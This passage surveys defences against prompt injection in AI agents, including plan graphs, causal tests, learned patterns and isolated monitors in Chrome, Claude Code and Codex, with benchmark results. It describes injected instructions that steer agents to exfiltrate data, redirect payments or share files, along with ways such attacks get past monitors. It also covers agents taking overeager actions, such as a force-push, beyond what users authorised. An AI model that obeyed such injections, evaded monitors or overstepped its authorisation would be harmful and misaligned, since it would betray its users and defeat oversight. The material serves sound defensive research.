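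Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives the example of an AI travel agent that reads a review site while planning a beach holiday. A hidden instruction on the site tells it to summarise the user's chat history and send the summary to an outside address. If PromptGuard 2 detects the instruction, the software drops the page. If it doesn't, AlignmentCheck, which reads the agent's reasoning, can halt the agent as soon as it turns from planning the trip to summarising the chat. A monitor that checked only tool calls would have nothing to examine until the agent tried to send the summary. However, some designs hide the reasoning from the monitor because it may repeat whatever argument misled the agent.

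Chennabasappa and colleagues ran the guardrails on AgentDojo. The Daily Pac's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025) gives their results separately and together:

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 17.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 alone | 7.5% |
| AlignmentCheck alone | 2.9% |
| Both | 1.75% |

AlignmentCheck blocked more attacks than PromptGuard 2. Of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, AlignmentCheck alone let through about 16% and PromptGuard 2 alone about 43%. If their misses had been independent, the two together would have let through about 7%, for an attack success rate of 1.2%. The measured rate was 1.75%, which suggests that some attacks tend to get past both. The combination also lowered utility, to 42.7%.

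*Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary of the paper, reports that AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks on a private dataset, with a false positive rate of 2.5%. At those rates, in the support agent's month of 1,000 harmless calls and 10 harmful ones, it would raise about 25 false alarms and catch about 8 harmful calls. Chennabasappa and colleagues call AlignmentCheck "still experimental", although Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production.

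### When the user hands over the decision

Task Shield, OpenAI's guardrail and AlignmentCheck all check the agent against the user's request, so they work best when the request is specific. Many requests are not, as in Jia and colleagues' example of a user who tells the agent to complete the tasks on a to-do list. The agent opens the list and finds two items, paying the electricity bill and buying groceries. The user wants both done, but the instructions to do them appear only in a tool result, not in the request.

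The ContributesTo relation can handle this because it takes the conversation into account, and the conversation now includes the list. Paying the bill helps complete the list, so it scores 1. Suppose other people can edit the list, and one adds an item telling the agent to send $400 to an account for garden repairs. Sending the money also helps complete the list, so it scores 1 too. Task Shield's prompt warns the model that instructions from tools may not be trustworthy, but the electricity bill came from the same tool, and a model that simply followed the warning would refuse to pay that as well.

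The same thing happens with the support agent if the employee types "deal with this ticket" instead of asking for a draft. A refund now looks like a sensible way to deal with a late parcel, and its score rises from 0 to nearly 1. The employee's earlier request protected the shop from the thief because it was narrow.

Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, built TAB, a benchmark for this problem. They started with 89 command-line tasks for agents. In each task, they moved a detail the agent needed from the request to somewhere the agent would naturally look, such as a comment in a file. Next to this cue they placed a distractor, a plausible instruction unrelated to the user's goal. In one task, the user wants data recovered from a damaged database. The cue is that a log file is corrupted and that there should be 11 records. The distractor is an instruction to save the operating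 system's kernel version to a file.

Mavali and colleagues calculate a task-alignment score, T = U × R. Cue utilisation, U, is how often the agent completes a task after seeing the cue, counting only tasks it can do with full instructions. Distraction resistance, R, is how often it ignores a distractor it has seen. Because the score is a product, an agent that follows everything or ignores everything scores close to zero.

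| Model | Cue utilisation | Distraction resistance | Task alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 12% | 9% |

GPT-5.5 was the best of the ten models tested at completing the original tasks, and it usually finished the user's work here too, but it also did the extra work. Opus 4.7 refused the kernel instruction, saying that it had not come from the user. But the cue had not come from the user either, and the model used it, so it must have distinguished the two partly by judging their relevance.

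A careful attacker would make injected instructions look relevant to the user's task. MiniMax-M2.7, an open-weight model, ignored 88% of distractors unrelated to the task, but only 50% of those written to fit it. In tests on two models, a useful cue nearby raised the rate at which they followed distractors by 9 to 19 percentage points.

Defences that clean tool results perform poorly on the benchmark. With no defence, GPT-5.4 mini carried out the distractor in 65% of runs and completed 36% of the tasks. A sanitiser called SIC cut the distractor rate to 3%, but task completion fell to 1% because SIC removed the cues along with the distractors. Task Shield did much better with this model, which carried out the distractor in 7% of runs and still completed 33% of the tasks.

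The result didn't carry over to MiniMax-M2.7 or Qwen-3.6, the other two models that Mavali and colleagues tried. They attribute this to the shield's use of the agent's own model as the judge, which helps only if that model can tell a cue from a distractor. An operator could use a stronger model for the judge than for the agent. But TAB's distractors were harmless and weren't designed to fool a judge, so a good score on TAB would not show that the judge could reject a false item on a to-do list.

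Another approach is to limit how a source such as a to-do list can affect the agent's actions. *AgentTracer* (2026) turns the user's request into a record of permitted operations and the people, files or accounts they may involve. If the user has explicitly authorised a source to supply missing details, the system fills them in from that source, but the source can't expand the agent's permissions. For instance, if a user says "pay the bills on my to-do list", the list could supply the payee and the amount, but the agent would not be permitted to share a folder, even if that were an item on the list.

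A monitor would still allow the invented bill for garden repairs, because the user authorised paying bills from the list. A request to complete everything on the list is harder to judge, because anyone who can write to the list can also choose which operations the agent performs. The monitor could block the $400 payment and allow the electricity payment only if it had a record of who added each item or asked the user.

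## Can the expected actions be worked out without trusting what the agent has read?

Task Shield would accept the invented bill for garden repairs because it treats the to-do list as part of the task, and text that helps define a task can easily seem to serve it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check the agent's actions against something injected text can't influence. They have tried a plan made before the agent reads anything, a record of earlier runs, and a repeat of the agent's latest step with the untrusted text reworded or removed.

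### Planning before the agent reads anything

Liang, Hu and colleagues, in *SIEVE*, have a language model turn the user's request into an intent graph before the agent starts work. The model receives only the request and descriptions of the available tools. Each node in the graph is a tool call that the task should need, and the links between nodes give the order. For every argument, the graph also records where the value should come from:

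- a literal, which is a value stated in the request;
- a field, which is a named part of an earlier tool's structured result;
- an output, which is an earlier result as a whole, for cases where the planner can't tell in advance which part will supply the value.

Suppose an employee asks the support agent to read ticket 52 and refund $20 to the card on the customer's order. The graph might look like this:

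| Expected call | Argument | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket | Ticket number | Literal: 52 |
| Look up the order | Order number | Output: the text of the ticket |
| Issue the refund | Amount | Literal: $20 |
| Issue the refund | Account | Field: the payment card in the order record |

When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code looks for an unfinished node that uses the same tool and whose earlier steps are complete. If exactly one node fits, the code compares the call's arguments with the values from the recorded sources. If every argument matches, the call runs immediately, with no further model involved.

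Reading ticket 52 passes this test. The order lookup is unresolved because the ticket is free text and the code can't pick out the order number. If the thief uses the ticket to ask for the refund to go to a new bank account, and the agent complies, the call is a deviation because the order record holds a different account. The scope check passed this ticket because refunds are on topic, but the graph shows the change of account because the request fixed where the account number had to come from.

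Deviations and unresolved calls go to a second check, since an agent can have good reasons for leaving the plan. SIEVE gives each of these calls a score,

S = 0.1R + 0.7N + 0.1P + 0.1(1 − K).

R measures how closely the agent's stated reason for the call resembles the user's request. N is a language model's judgement of whether the task needs the call. P is a reliability score for the source behind the call, and K is a fixed risk score for the tool, such as 0.1 for a web search and 1.0 for sending money. SIEVE allows the call if S is at least 0.8, blocks it if S is 0.5 or less, and asks the user otherwise. It adds approved calls to the graph.

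Suppose both calls get 0.8 for R and 0.5 for P. If the order lookup gets 0.9 for N and 0.2 for K, its total is 0.84 and it runs. If the refund to the new account gets 0.4 for N and 1.0 for K, its total is 0.41 and SIEVE blocks it. The refund would need an N of about 0.96 to run without the user's approval.

The outcome therefore depends mostly on one model's judgement. That model also receives evidence from earlier tool results, so injected text can still reach the second check, although the model is told to treat the evidence as fact and never as authorisation. When Liang and colleagues removed N from the score in a test on AgentDojo with Kimi K2, attack success rose from 0.53% to 4.95%.

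With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the agent, SIEVE cut the average success rate of four stock AgentDojo attacks from 11.99% to 0.34%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 89.69% to 87.63%. But AgentDojo suits a planner, because its users mostly say what they want done. In AgentLure, a newer benchmark, the agent has to work out the right action from what it finds. SIEVE cut attack success on AgentLure from 33.1% to 5.94% with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent. The agent completed 97.5% of ordinary tasks with SIEVE and 100% without it.

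IPIGuard, which holds the agent more strictly to a graph drawn up in advance, did better against the AgentLure attacks, letting through 2.81%, but it completed only 42.5% of the ordinary tasks. A planner can't list a step it has no reason to expect. SIEVE avoids most of the resulting loss by letting the second check approve new steps.

SIEVE's checks used 4,833 of the 17,837 tokens that an average AgentLure task required. The plan also saved time. When Liang and colleagues sent every monitored call to the second check, a task took 2.74 seconds instead of 2.07, with no increase in tasks completed.

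*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) also plans from the request and the tool descriptions alone, but its plan is an unordered set of calls. It runs any call that exactly matches a planned one and blocks any call to a tool missing from the plan. If the tool is in the plan but the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether to allow the call.

PlanGuard was tested with DeepSeek-V3.2 on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attack cases. The agent was told to obey commands in tool results so that more attacks would work. PlanGuard cut attack success from 72.8% to zero. Without the judge, its false positive rate was 27% on attacks meant to do direct harm and 38% on those meant to steal data. Exact matching is too strict because a planner may write "last_week" where the agent writes "lastweek". With the judge, the rates fell to 1.0% and 3.3%.

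The zero is largely due to the choice of benchmark. InjecAgent has 17 tools for the users' tasks and 62 for the attacks, so an attack usually requires a tool that the user's task does not. PlanGuard blocks all such tools without consulting the judge, and it would also block them if an uncompromised agent discovered that it needed one.

### Learning from earlier runs

Planning starts afresh with every request, although a bank's agent may have paid thousands of bills before. *AGENT-SENTRY* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses records of the agent's earlier runs, both in ordinary use and under simulated attack. It separates tools that fetch information from tools that change something. For each change, it records which fetches came before and whether each argument came from the user's request or from a fetched result. It ignores the arguments' values, so paying two different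 bills can produce the same pattern.

These patterns form three functionality graphs, one for patterns seen only in ordinary runs, one for those seen only in attacks, and one for those seen in both. Agent-Sentry runs a call that fits the ordinary graph and blocks one that fits the attack graph. For example, forwarding an email and then deleting it might appear only in attacks that try to hide their traces.

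If a pattern appears in both kinds of run, or in neither, a judge model decides whether the call fits the user's request. The judge receives the request, the calls so far and the proposed call, but none of the fetched text.

Sequeira and colleagues built a dataset of 1,455 ordinary runs and 5,278 attacks, mostly adapted from AgentDojo. When the graphs covered every run, Agent-Sentry allowed 94.61% of the ordinary runs and 9.46% of the attacks. The judge alone allowed 90.96% of the ordinary runs and 19.00% of the attacks, so the learned patterns improved both figures.

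But that test used the same runs that were used to build the graphs. When Sequeira and colleagues built the graphs from half the runs and again tested on all of them, the share of ordinary runs allowed fell to 79.55%. If Agent-Sentry still allowed about 95% of the familiar runs, it must have allowed only about 64% of the new ones. Part of the drop came from ordinary runs whose patterns had previously appeared only in attacks, because Agent-Sentry blocks such runs without sending them to the judge. Unusual but legitimate tasks are especially likely to be blocked this way, because simulated attacks may cover rare combinations of tools more thoroughly than ordinary use does.

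Collecting more runs helps with unusual tasks but can't distinguish an attack from a legitimate task with the same pattern. For example, a user may ask the agent to read a bill and pay the account named in it. If an attacker changes the account number in the bill, the agent makes the same sequence of calls, with each argument coming from the same source.

Even with every run recorded, 61.56% of runs in the banking workplace went to the judge, and 13.16% of attacks got through. In the travel workplace, the figures were 26.88% and 2.33%. Attack success across the whole dataset was slightly higher with complete graphs than with half-complete ones, because some patterns Agent-Sentry had been blocking also appeared in newly recorded honest runs and so counted as legitimate.

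On AgentDojo, Agent-Sentry reduced attack success from 47.69% to 3.70% while completing 76.30% of ordinary tasks, compared with 77.32% without it. Average time rose from 4.03 to 7.89 seconds. The paper names both GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini for this comparison, but the attack success rate without Agent-Sentry matches the published figure for GPT-4o. Since the data Agent-Sentry learned from came largely from AgentDojo, these results don't show how it would handle unfamiliar tasks.

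### Testing what caused a call

A causal test, which needs no plan or history, changes what the agent has read and checks whether the agent still proposes the same tool call.

AttriGuard, the defence by He and colleagues, starts from a quantity called the control effect of the tool results on a call c:

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c).

Here p(c) is the probability that the agent proposes c after reading the original results, and p₀(c) is the probability that it does so after reading results that carry the same information but cannot steer it. Suppose the support agent would export the customer list with probability 0.80 after reading the original ticket and 0.01 after reading the harmless version. The control effect is ln(0.80/0.01), or about 4.4. If the probabilities for drafting a reply are 0.90 and 0.85, the effect is only 0.06. The ticket is causing the export, while the employee's request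 is enough to explain the reply.

An operator can't usually calculate this, because commercial models don't reveal the probabilities and nobody can produce a perfectly harmless version of a text. AttriGuard approximates it in three steps:

1. A language model rewrites each new tool result. It turns structured data into prose and commands into descriptions, so an order to send a report becomes a remark that, according to the text, someone ought to send it.
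2. The agent receives the user's task, its own past actions and the rewritten results, and proposes its next step again.
3. AttriGuard looks for the original call among the new proposals. If it finds the same function with the same arguments, the call runs. If only the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the original call is still consistent with the task. If the function is missing, AttriGuard blocks the call and returns a warning to the agent.

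Keeping the past actions fixed prevents the two runs from diverging for reasons unrelated to an injection. The live agent keeps working from the original text, because rewriting can lose details. When He et al. made GPT-4.1 mini act on the rewritten text alone, it completed 61.76% of ordinary tasks, down from 70.59%.

On AgentDojo, AttriGuard cut the average success rate of stock attacks from 16.89% to zero with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15.48% to zero with Llama 3.3 70B. The share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 57.61% to 67.39% with Gemini but fell from 59.78% to 54.35% with Llama. Tasks under attack took about three times as long, increasing from 11 to 32 seconds with Gemini.

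Long tasks are more prone to false alarms, because every legitimate call has to reappear in its own rerun. If each call had a 1% chance of not reappearing, a task with 18 calls would have about a 17% chance of at least one false alarm. The longest travel tasks in AgentDojo need 18 calls, and Llama completed about 20% fewer of the travel tasks with AttriGuard than without it.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, remove text instead of rewriting it. Their test runs only when the agent proposes an action with serious effects, such as sending or writing something. For a proposed call Y and a part X of the context C, they calculate

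Δ(X) = [log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)] / |Y|,

where |Y| is the length of the call in tokens. This gives the influence of X on the call. CausalArmor compares the influence of the user's request, U, with that of each untrusted tool result, S, and flags S if

Δ(S) > Δ(U) − τ.

The operator sets the margin τ, which is 0 by default. A higher margin flags more results.

For example, an employee asks the agent to read a ticket and send whichever standard apology fits. The ticket complains about a late delivery and also contains the instruction to email out the customer list. With invented log probabilities, and two possible calls of 20 tokens each, the calculation looks like this:

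| | Send the late-delivery apology | Email the customer list |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability with everything | −12 | −10 |
| Without the employee's request | −42 | −11 |
| Without the ticket | −24 | −50 |
| Influence of the request | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| Influence of the ticket | 0.6 | 2.0 |

With a margin of 0, CausalArmor flags the ticket only when the agent tries to email the list. With a margin of 1, it would also flag the ticket when the agent tries to send the apology, because 0.6 is greater than 1.5 − 1.

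The task continues after a flag. A language model removes instructions from the ticket but keeps the facts, and CausalArmor blanks out the agent's later reasoning in case it repeats the injected argument. The agent then proposes its next action again. In tests by Kim and colleagues, leaving the old reasoning in place raised average attack success from 0.29% to 1.75%.

Since commercial models often can't supply the log probabilities, a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, calculates them. It can score all the versions of the context in one batch, so the test adds little time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, CausalArmor cut the success rate of the main stock attack from 32.47% to 0.62%, and ordinary tasks took 1.30 times as long as without a defence. Stronger models completed fewer ordinary tasks with CausalArmor than without it. Gemini 3 Pro's completion rate fell from 92.78% to 86.60%, and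 Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 89.44% to 82.47%.

Kim and colleagues also ran a harder test, DoomArena, in which a language model follows a shop agent's conversation and alters the product catalogue in response. The attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro fell from 88.87% to 3.65%.

They also prove an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds:

P(success) ≤ T × M × e^−(β + γ).

T is the number of steps and M is the number of harmful actions available. The margin β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action when the suspect text is absent, and γ measures how much the cleaned text favours that action. For 10 steps and 5 harmful actions, a combined margin of 8 limits the risk to 1.7%, but a combined margin of 4 limits it only to 92%. The proof assumes that both margins are positive. For γ, that means assuming the cleaning worked, so an operator can't use the formula to check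 whether it did.

Removing one result at a time can also miss an attack spread over several results, because the other parts of the attack remain. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that an attack usually needs one decisive passage to trigger the harmful call.

### A rival's test of the causal monitors

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a different system from Agent-Sentry, tests for influence that builds up over several steps. After each tool result, it reruns the agent's next step without carrying out any calls. It does this with both the original result and a cleaned version, running each once with the user's request and once with a fixed question about whether the text is meant to direct the agent.

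The most important comparison keeps the user's request in place. If the agent exports the customer list after reading the original ticket but not after reading the cleaned one, the ticket caused the export. AgentSentry also tracks the scores across three consecutive tool results, so it can catch a gradual shift. When it detects one, it cleans the result and lets the agent continue.

Zhang and colleagues compared AgentSentry with earlier defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and three kinds of stock attack. The last column below gives the share of ordinary tasks in which the defence wrongly intervened. This is a stricter measure than the share of harmless calls blocked, because a single false alarm counts against the whole task.

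| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.17% | 78.35% | 0% |
| IPIGuard | 5.27% | 71.13% | 44.33% |
| Task Shield | 4.93% | 71.13% | 22.68% |
| CausalArmor | 12.23% | 71.13% | 57.73% |
| AttriGuard | 4.15% | 73.20% | 25.77% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 76.29% | 2.06% |

CausalArmor and AttriGuard do much worse here than in their developers' own tests. Developers know how to set up their own systems, so a rival's test may understate what a system can do. The choice of cases may also matter, since He and colleagues left out some that AttriGuard isn't designed to handle.

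However, CausalArmor's loss of utility, about 7 percentage points, is close to what Kim and colleagues measured with stronger models. Its many false alarms prevent relatively few tasks from being completed, probably because the agent gets another try after each one. The results differ much more on attack success, and an operator would need to test CausalArmor with their own agent and tools to resolve that difference.

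### When the content should influence the action

A causal test assumes that the user's request should be the main reason for a call. Bill payments don't fit that assumption well, because the amount and account number are in the bill. Without the bill, the exact payment is almost impossible to predict, so CausalArmor may flag a legitimate payment. If the cleaning model keeps the account number, the user loses only a little time. But if a thief has changed the number, the cleaning model will probably keep the false one, because it looks like an ordinary fact.

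AttriGuard better handles cases where the text should influence the agent, because its rewriting keeps the information in the text. The AttriGuard paper gives the example of a user who wants an email sent to Alice if a web page is in English and to Bob if it isn't. If the page is in English, the rewritten version is too, so the email to Alice passes the test. An email to Carol prompted by an injected instruction should fail, because neither the user's request nor the page's language gives the agent a reason to write to her. However, rewriting also keeps false information, such as a false account number.

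He and colleagues also used an automated attacker to search for text that could get past AttriGuard. All its successful attacks involved an action that could plausibly help with the user's task, mostly visiting a particular website. The attacker could replace the command to visit the site with a mention that more information was available there. Rewriting this text changed little because it no longer contained an order, so the agent chose to visit the site in both runs.

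The expected actions are even harder to work out when the agent must decide what to do entirely from untrusted text. In their AgentDojo tests, He and colleagues excluded such tasks, as well as attacks that only change what the agent writes. Together, these made up 62 of the 944 attack cases.

Liang and colleagues kept delegated tasks in their AgentLure tests, and all 19 attacks that got past SIEVE were in these tasks. In one, the user asked the agent to carry out the action item in a calendar event called "Introductory Meeting". An attacker had replaced the event's description with an instruction to give an outsider edit access to a budget file. The plan correctly sent the agent to the calendar, and the second check approved the sharing because it appeared to be the event's action item. The original description was gone, so SIEVE could have caught the change only with evidence from outside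 the run, such as an authenticated copy of the event.

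## What should the monitor be allowed to see?

SIEVE's second check could read the false calendar event, and the attacker's text misled it. Agent-Sentry's judge receives no fetched text, so it could not have been misled that way. But it would have seen only a request to carry out a calendar item and a proposal to share a budget file, with no way to find out what the event said.

A monitor that reads untrusted content can be misled by the same text that misled the agent, but withholding that content also withholds the evidence that explains many of the agent's actions, including legitimate ones.

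*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which defines agents and monitors mathematically, describes a very strict form of isolation. When an agent asks to read something untrusted, the monitor computes

mdecide(μ, t, []),

where μ is the monitor's own state, t is the tool that would fetch the text, and [] is an empty list of arguments. The text is not an input to the function, so it can't affect the decision. The monitor can still respond to the fact that a read took place. In one version, its state is the set of tools the agent may use, and any untrusted read removes a fixed group of tools from that set. If the group included the support agent's export tool, opening any ticket would make the export unavailable, whatever the ticket contained. An employee with a good reason to read a ticket and then export the list would be out of luck.

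Most products need finer judgements than that, so they use a language model as the monitor and control what it reads. Google's Chrome browser and the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, each do this differently.

| What the monitor receives | Chrome's User Alignment Critic | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
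| Proposed action | Metadata only | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier tool calls | No | Yes, except read-only lookups | A selection |
| Web pages and other tool results | No | No | A selection |
| Agent's own messages | No | No | Yes |

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Chrome's agent can carry out tasks on websites, such as filling a shopping cart. The planner model that proposes each action also reads the pages, which exposes it to anything strangers have written there. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) introduced a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks whether each proposed action serves the user's stated goal before the browser carries it out.

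Suppose the user wants a T-shirt, and an instruction hidden in a product review leads the planner to propose buying a gift card for a stranger. The Critic, which never sees the review, compares the proposal with the user's request and vetoes the purchase. The planner receives feedback so that it can make a new plan. It still has the review in its context and may propose the gift card again. After repeated failures, it can return control to the user.

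Chrome's design draws partly on the dual-LLM pattern, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that controls the tools, and on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind research system that develops the same idea. Chrome applies the separation less strictly, because its planner both reads pages and proposes actions. The isolated model only approves or rejects those actions.

Parker argues that the Critic has less context but also a simpler job. That holds for the gift card, but not for a wrong action that looks like the right one. If the user asks for the cheapest plain T-shirt and a false review steers the planner to an expensive one, the Critic sees only a proposal to add a T-shirt to the cart. It could detect the error only if the metadata included the prices of both shirts. Parker doesn't list the metadata fields, and adding more is risky because a site's owner writes its button labels and product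 names and could put instructions in them.

Chrome therefore has other checks around the Critic. A separate classifier scans every page for injected instructions while the planner works, and the agent tries to get the user's permission before a purchase. The browser also limits which sites the agent can use for a task. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes the Critic as part of Chrome's auto browse feature and still limited to metadata. Neither post gives the Critic's error rates, so there is no public measure of how much the missing context affects its accuracy.

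The browser maker Brave gives its alignment checker the system prompt, the user's prompt and the main model's response, but no raw page content. The main model writes its response after reading the page, so the response may repeat an attacker's argument. Brave therefore says that isolating the checker from the page reduces the risk of manipulation but does not eliminate it.

### What Claude Code's classifier reads

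Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In its original mode, it asks the user before most of these actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a mode in which a language model, called the transcript classifier, decides whether to allow an action instead of the user. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, skip the classifier.

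For everything else, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software strips out the tool results because injected instructions arrive in them. It also strips out the agent's messages because an agent can write a persuasive excuse for a bad action, such as a claim that the user approved it earlier.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a file tells the agent to send the project's environment variables, which often include passwords, to a web address for validation. The classifier can't read the file, but it receives the agent's command to send secrets to an outside address. It can block that command because the user never asked for it, whatever the agent's reason for proposing it.

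Earlier tool calls matter more, because an agent can write a script to a file and run it several steps later. The command that runs the script doesn't show its contents, so the classifier has to evaluate that command together with the call that wrote the script.

Some of the attacker's text can still reach the classifier, because the agent writes its tool calls after reading that text. A misled agent could copy a passage into the body of an email or a comment in a script. Claude Code removes the description attached to each call and keeps only the part that will run, but that part can be long enough to contain the copied passage.

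When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a set of overeager actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic's explanation is that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence. The version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

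Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons, and the overeager actions involved no attacker. The comparisons are therefore evidence that extra text can make a monitor less accurate, but they don't measure how much hiding tool results protects against injected instructions.

### Two stages of classification

A model that reasons at length before each verdict makes fewer mistakes but costs more and slows the agent down. Auto mode therefore splits the work into two stages. In stage 1, the classifier is instructed to block if in doubt and generates a single token, yes or no. Most actions pass and run immediately. If stage 1 flags an action, stage 2 runs the same model on the same input, except that the final instruction is now to reason carefully before deciding. Because the rest of the input is unchanged, the system can reuse most of the computation from stage 1.

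Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured false negatives on 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts at exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone who shouldn't have it.

| | False positives, real calls | False negatives, overeager actions | False negatives, exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
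| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Stage 2 can only release actions that stage 1 has flagged, so it can't catch anything stage 1 missed. On the real calls, it cut false alarms from about 850 to 40, a drop of about 95%. On the exfiltration attempts, it increased misses from 18 to 57 because it released about 4% of the attempts that stage 1 had correctly flagged.

That is a good tradeoff for long sessions. If an agent proposes 200 harmless actions, stage 1 alone would block about 17 of them, and both stages together would block about one. A false alarm doesn't end the session, because the agent receives the reason for the block and can try another approach. After repeated blocks, the software returns the decision to the user.

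Overeager actions are harder to catch. Stage 2 let through about 11% of those that stage 1 had flagged. The final miss rate was 17%, but that is only about 9 misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code), and the agent might then try a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. The request is related to the command but doesn't authorise it. Showing the classifier more tool results wouldn't fix this kind of error, because the evidence about consent is in the user's messages, which it already receives. Anthropic tried changing the prompt, but every change that helped had drawbacks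 that outweighed the benefit.

### A separate probe for tool results

Hiding tool results from the classifier does not protect the agent, which has to read them to do its work. An injected instruction that takes over the agent could lead it to propose a call that the classifier accepts. Claude Code therefore has a second monitor, a probe that scans file contents, web pages and command output before the agent receives them. If the probe finds what looks like attempted manipulation, it warns the agent to distrust the content and return to the user's request.

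The probe reads untrusted text, so a well-written injection can fool it. The classifier never receives that text, so the probe's mistakes don't carry over to it. To succeed, an attack has to get past the probe, mislead the agent and produce a tool call that looks harmless given the user's messages.

An on-topic injection is more likely than most to do all three. The thief's refund request could pass both monitors if the employee had typed "deal with this ticket", because neither monitor has evidence of who wrote the request.

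### When one agent delegates to another

Claude Code can divide a task among several agents. A main agent writes an instruction for a subagent, which does part of the work and sends back a report. This complicates isolation because the classifier treats the user's messages as trustworthy, and inside the subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message.

Suppose a programmer asks for help with a failing test, and an instruction injected through a web page causes the main agent to tell a subagent to upload the project's code somewhere. A classifier that monitored only the subagent would see an attempted upload that matched the subagent's instructions.

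The classifier therefore checks the delegated task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with what the programmer asked for. If the task goes beyond that request, the classifier can refuse it. Once the subagent is running, each of its actions goes through the usual checks.

A subagent can also start with a legitimate task and read an injected instruction along the way. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its full history of actions and, according to Anthropic's current documentation, its final report. If the classifier finds a problem, the main agent still receives the report, with a security warning at the top.

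The check on return is weaker than the check at the start, because it gives a warning that helps only if the main agent heeds it, whereas a refusal at the start prevents the work. The classifier also has to read the final report, which is an agent's own prose and may repeat something from a malicious page. Auto mode otherwise hides this kind of text from the classifier. Any harmful action the main agent proposes as a result must still pass the ordinary check.

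Agents working in parallel can influence each other before any of them has finished. The classifier now also reviews the messages they send one another before Claude Code delivers them.

### Codex's Auto-review

Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and the network connections it can make. Users previously had two main options: approving each request to go beyond those limits, or removing the limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third option, which OpenAI released in April 2026. A separate agent reviews each request, weighing the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. The main agent is trying to finish the task, so it may treat the need for approval as one more obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether the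 action should run.

This reviewer reads much more than Claude Code's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, it typically receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact action awaiting approval. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks to gather missing facts, but rarely does.

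In an early version of the open-source code, *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, the developers explain that they show the reviewer tool results because deciding whether an action is justified often requires both what the agent looked up and what came back. They instruct the reviewer in its prompt to treat all of this material as untrusted evidence and never as instructions. This defence is inside the prompt and has the same limits as delimiters around tool results.

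Other parts of the code limit the damage a manipulated reviewer could do. The reviewer runs in a read-only sandbox and can't request more permissions. It ignores command rules set by the user or the project, since these could influence its verdict or approve commands automatically. If it times out, crashes or produces a malformed answer, the software refuses the request. An attacker who fools the reviewer can get a bad action approved but can't use the reviewer to carry out another one.

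The reviewer also has limited space for evidence, so it can lack a passage it needs even if it has permission to read everything. The early version allowed about 10,000 tokens for messages and 10,000 for tool calls and results, and it cut any single tool entry to about 1,000. If the user's messages alone exceeded their limit, the code replaced the whole transcript with a short placeholder. The reviewer then had to judge a network request, for example, without the tool call and result that explained it. A later fix by Lin, *fix(guardian): don't throw away transcript when over budget (#16956)*, keeps a shortened transcript instead.

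Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on synthetic prompt injections. It refused 99.3% of the harmful requests in three classes (running code from a remote source, stealing secrets and uploading data to outside services), but only 90.2% across all classes, which included destructive deletions and data tampering. They attribute most of the additional misses to actions that the reviewer classed as too minor to block, often with their agreement, so the lower figure partly reflects disagreement about what counts as dangerous. For an operator mainly worried about deleted or altered data, 90.2% is still the better starting point, because the 99.3% figure excludes those cases.

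The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that OpenAI's staff had manually approved. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and never reached the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

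The 99.3% recall for Auto-review and the 5.7% miss rate for auto mode don't prove that a monitor should read tool results. OpenAI and Anthropic used different models and made their own test cases, and neither tested one monitor on the same injections with and without the tool results. Trębacz and colleagues also acknowledge that red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, found cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving commands. The figures are from April, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) notes that OpenAI has since released a new version.

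### Looked up or invented?

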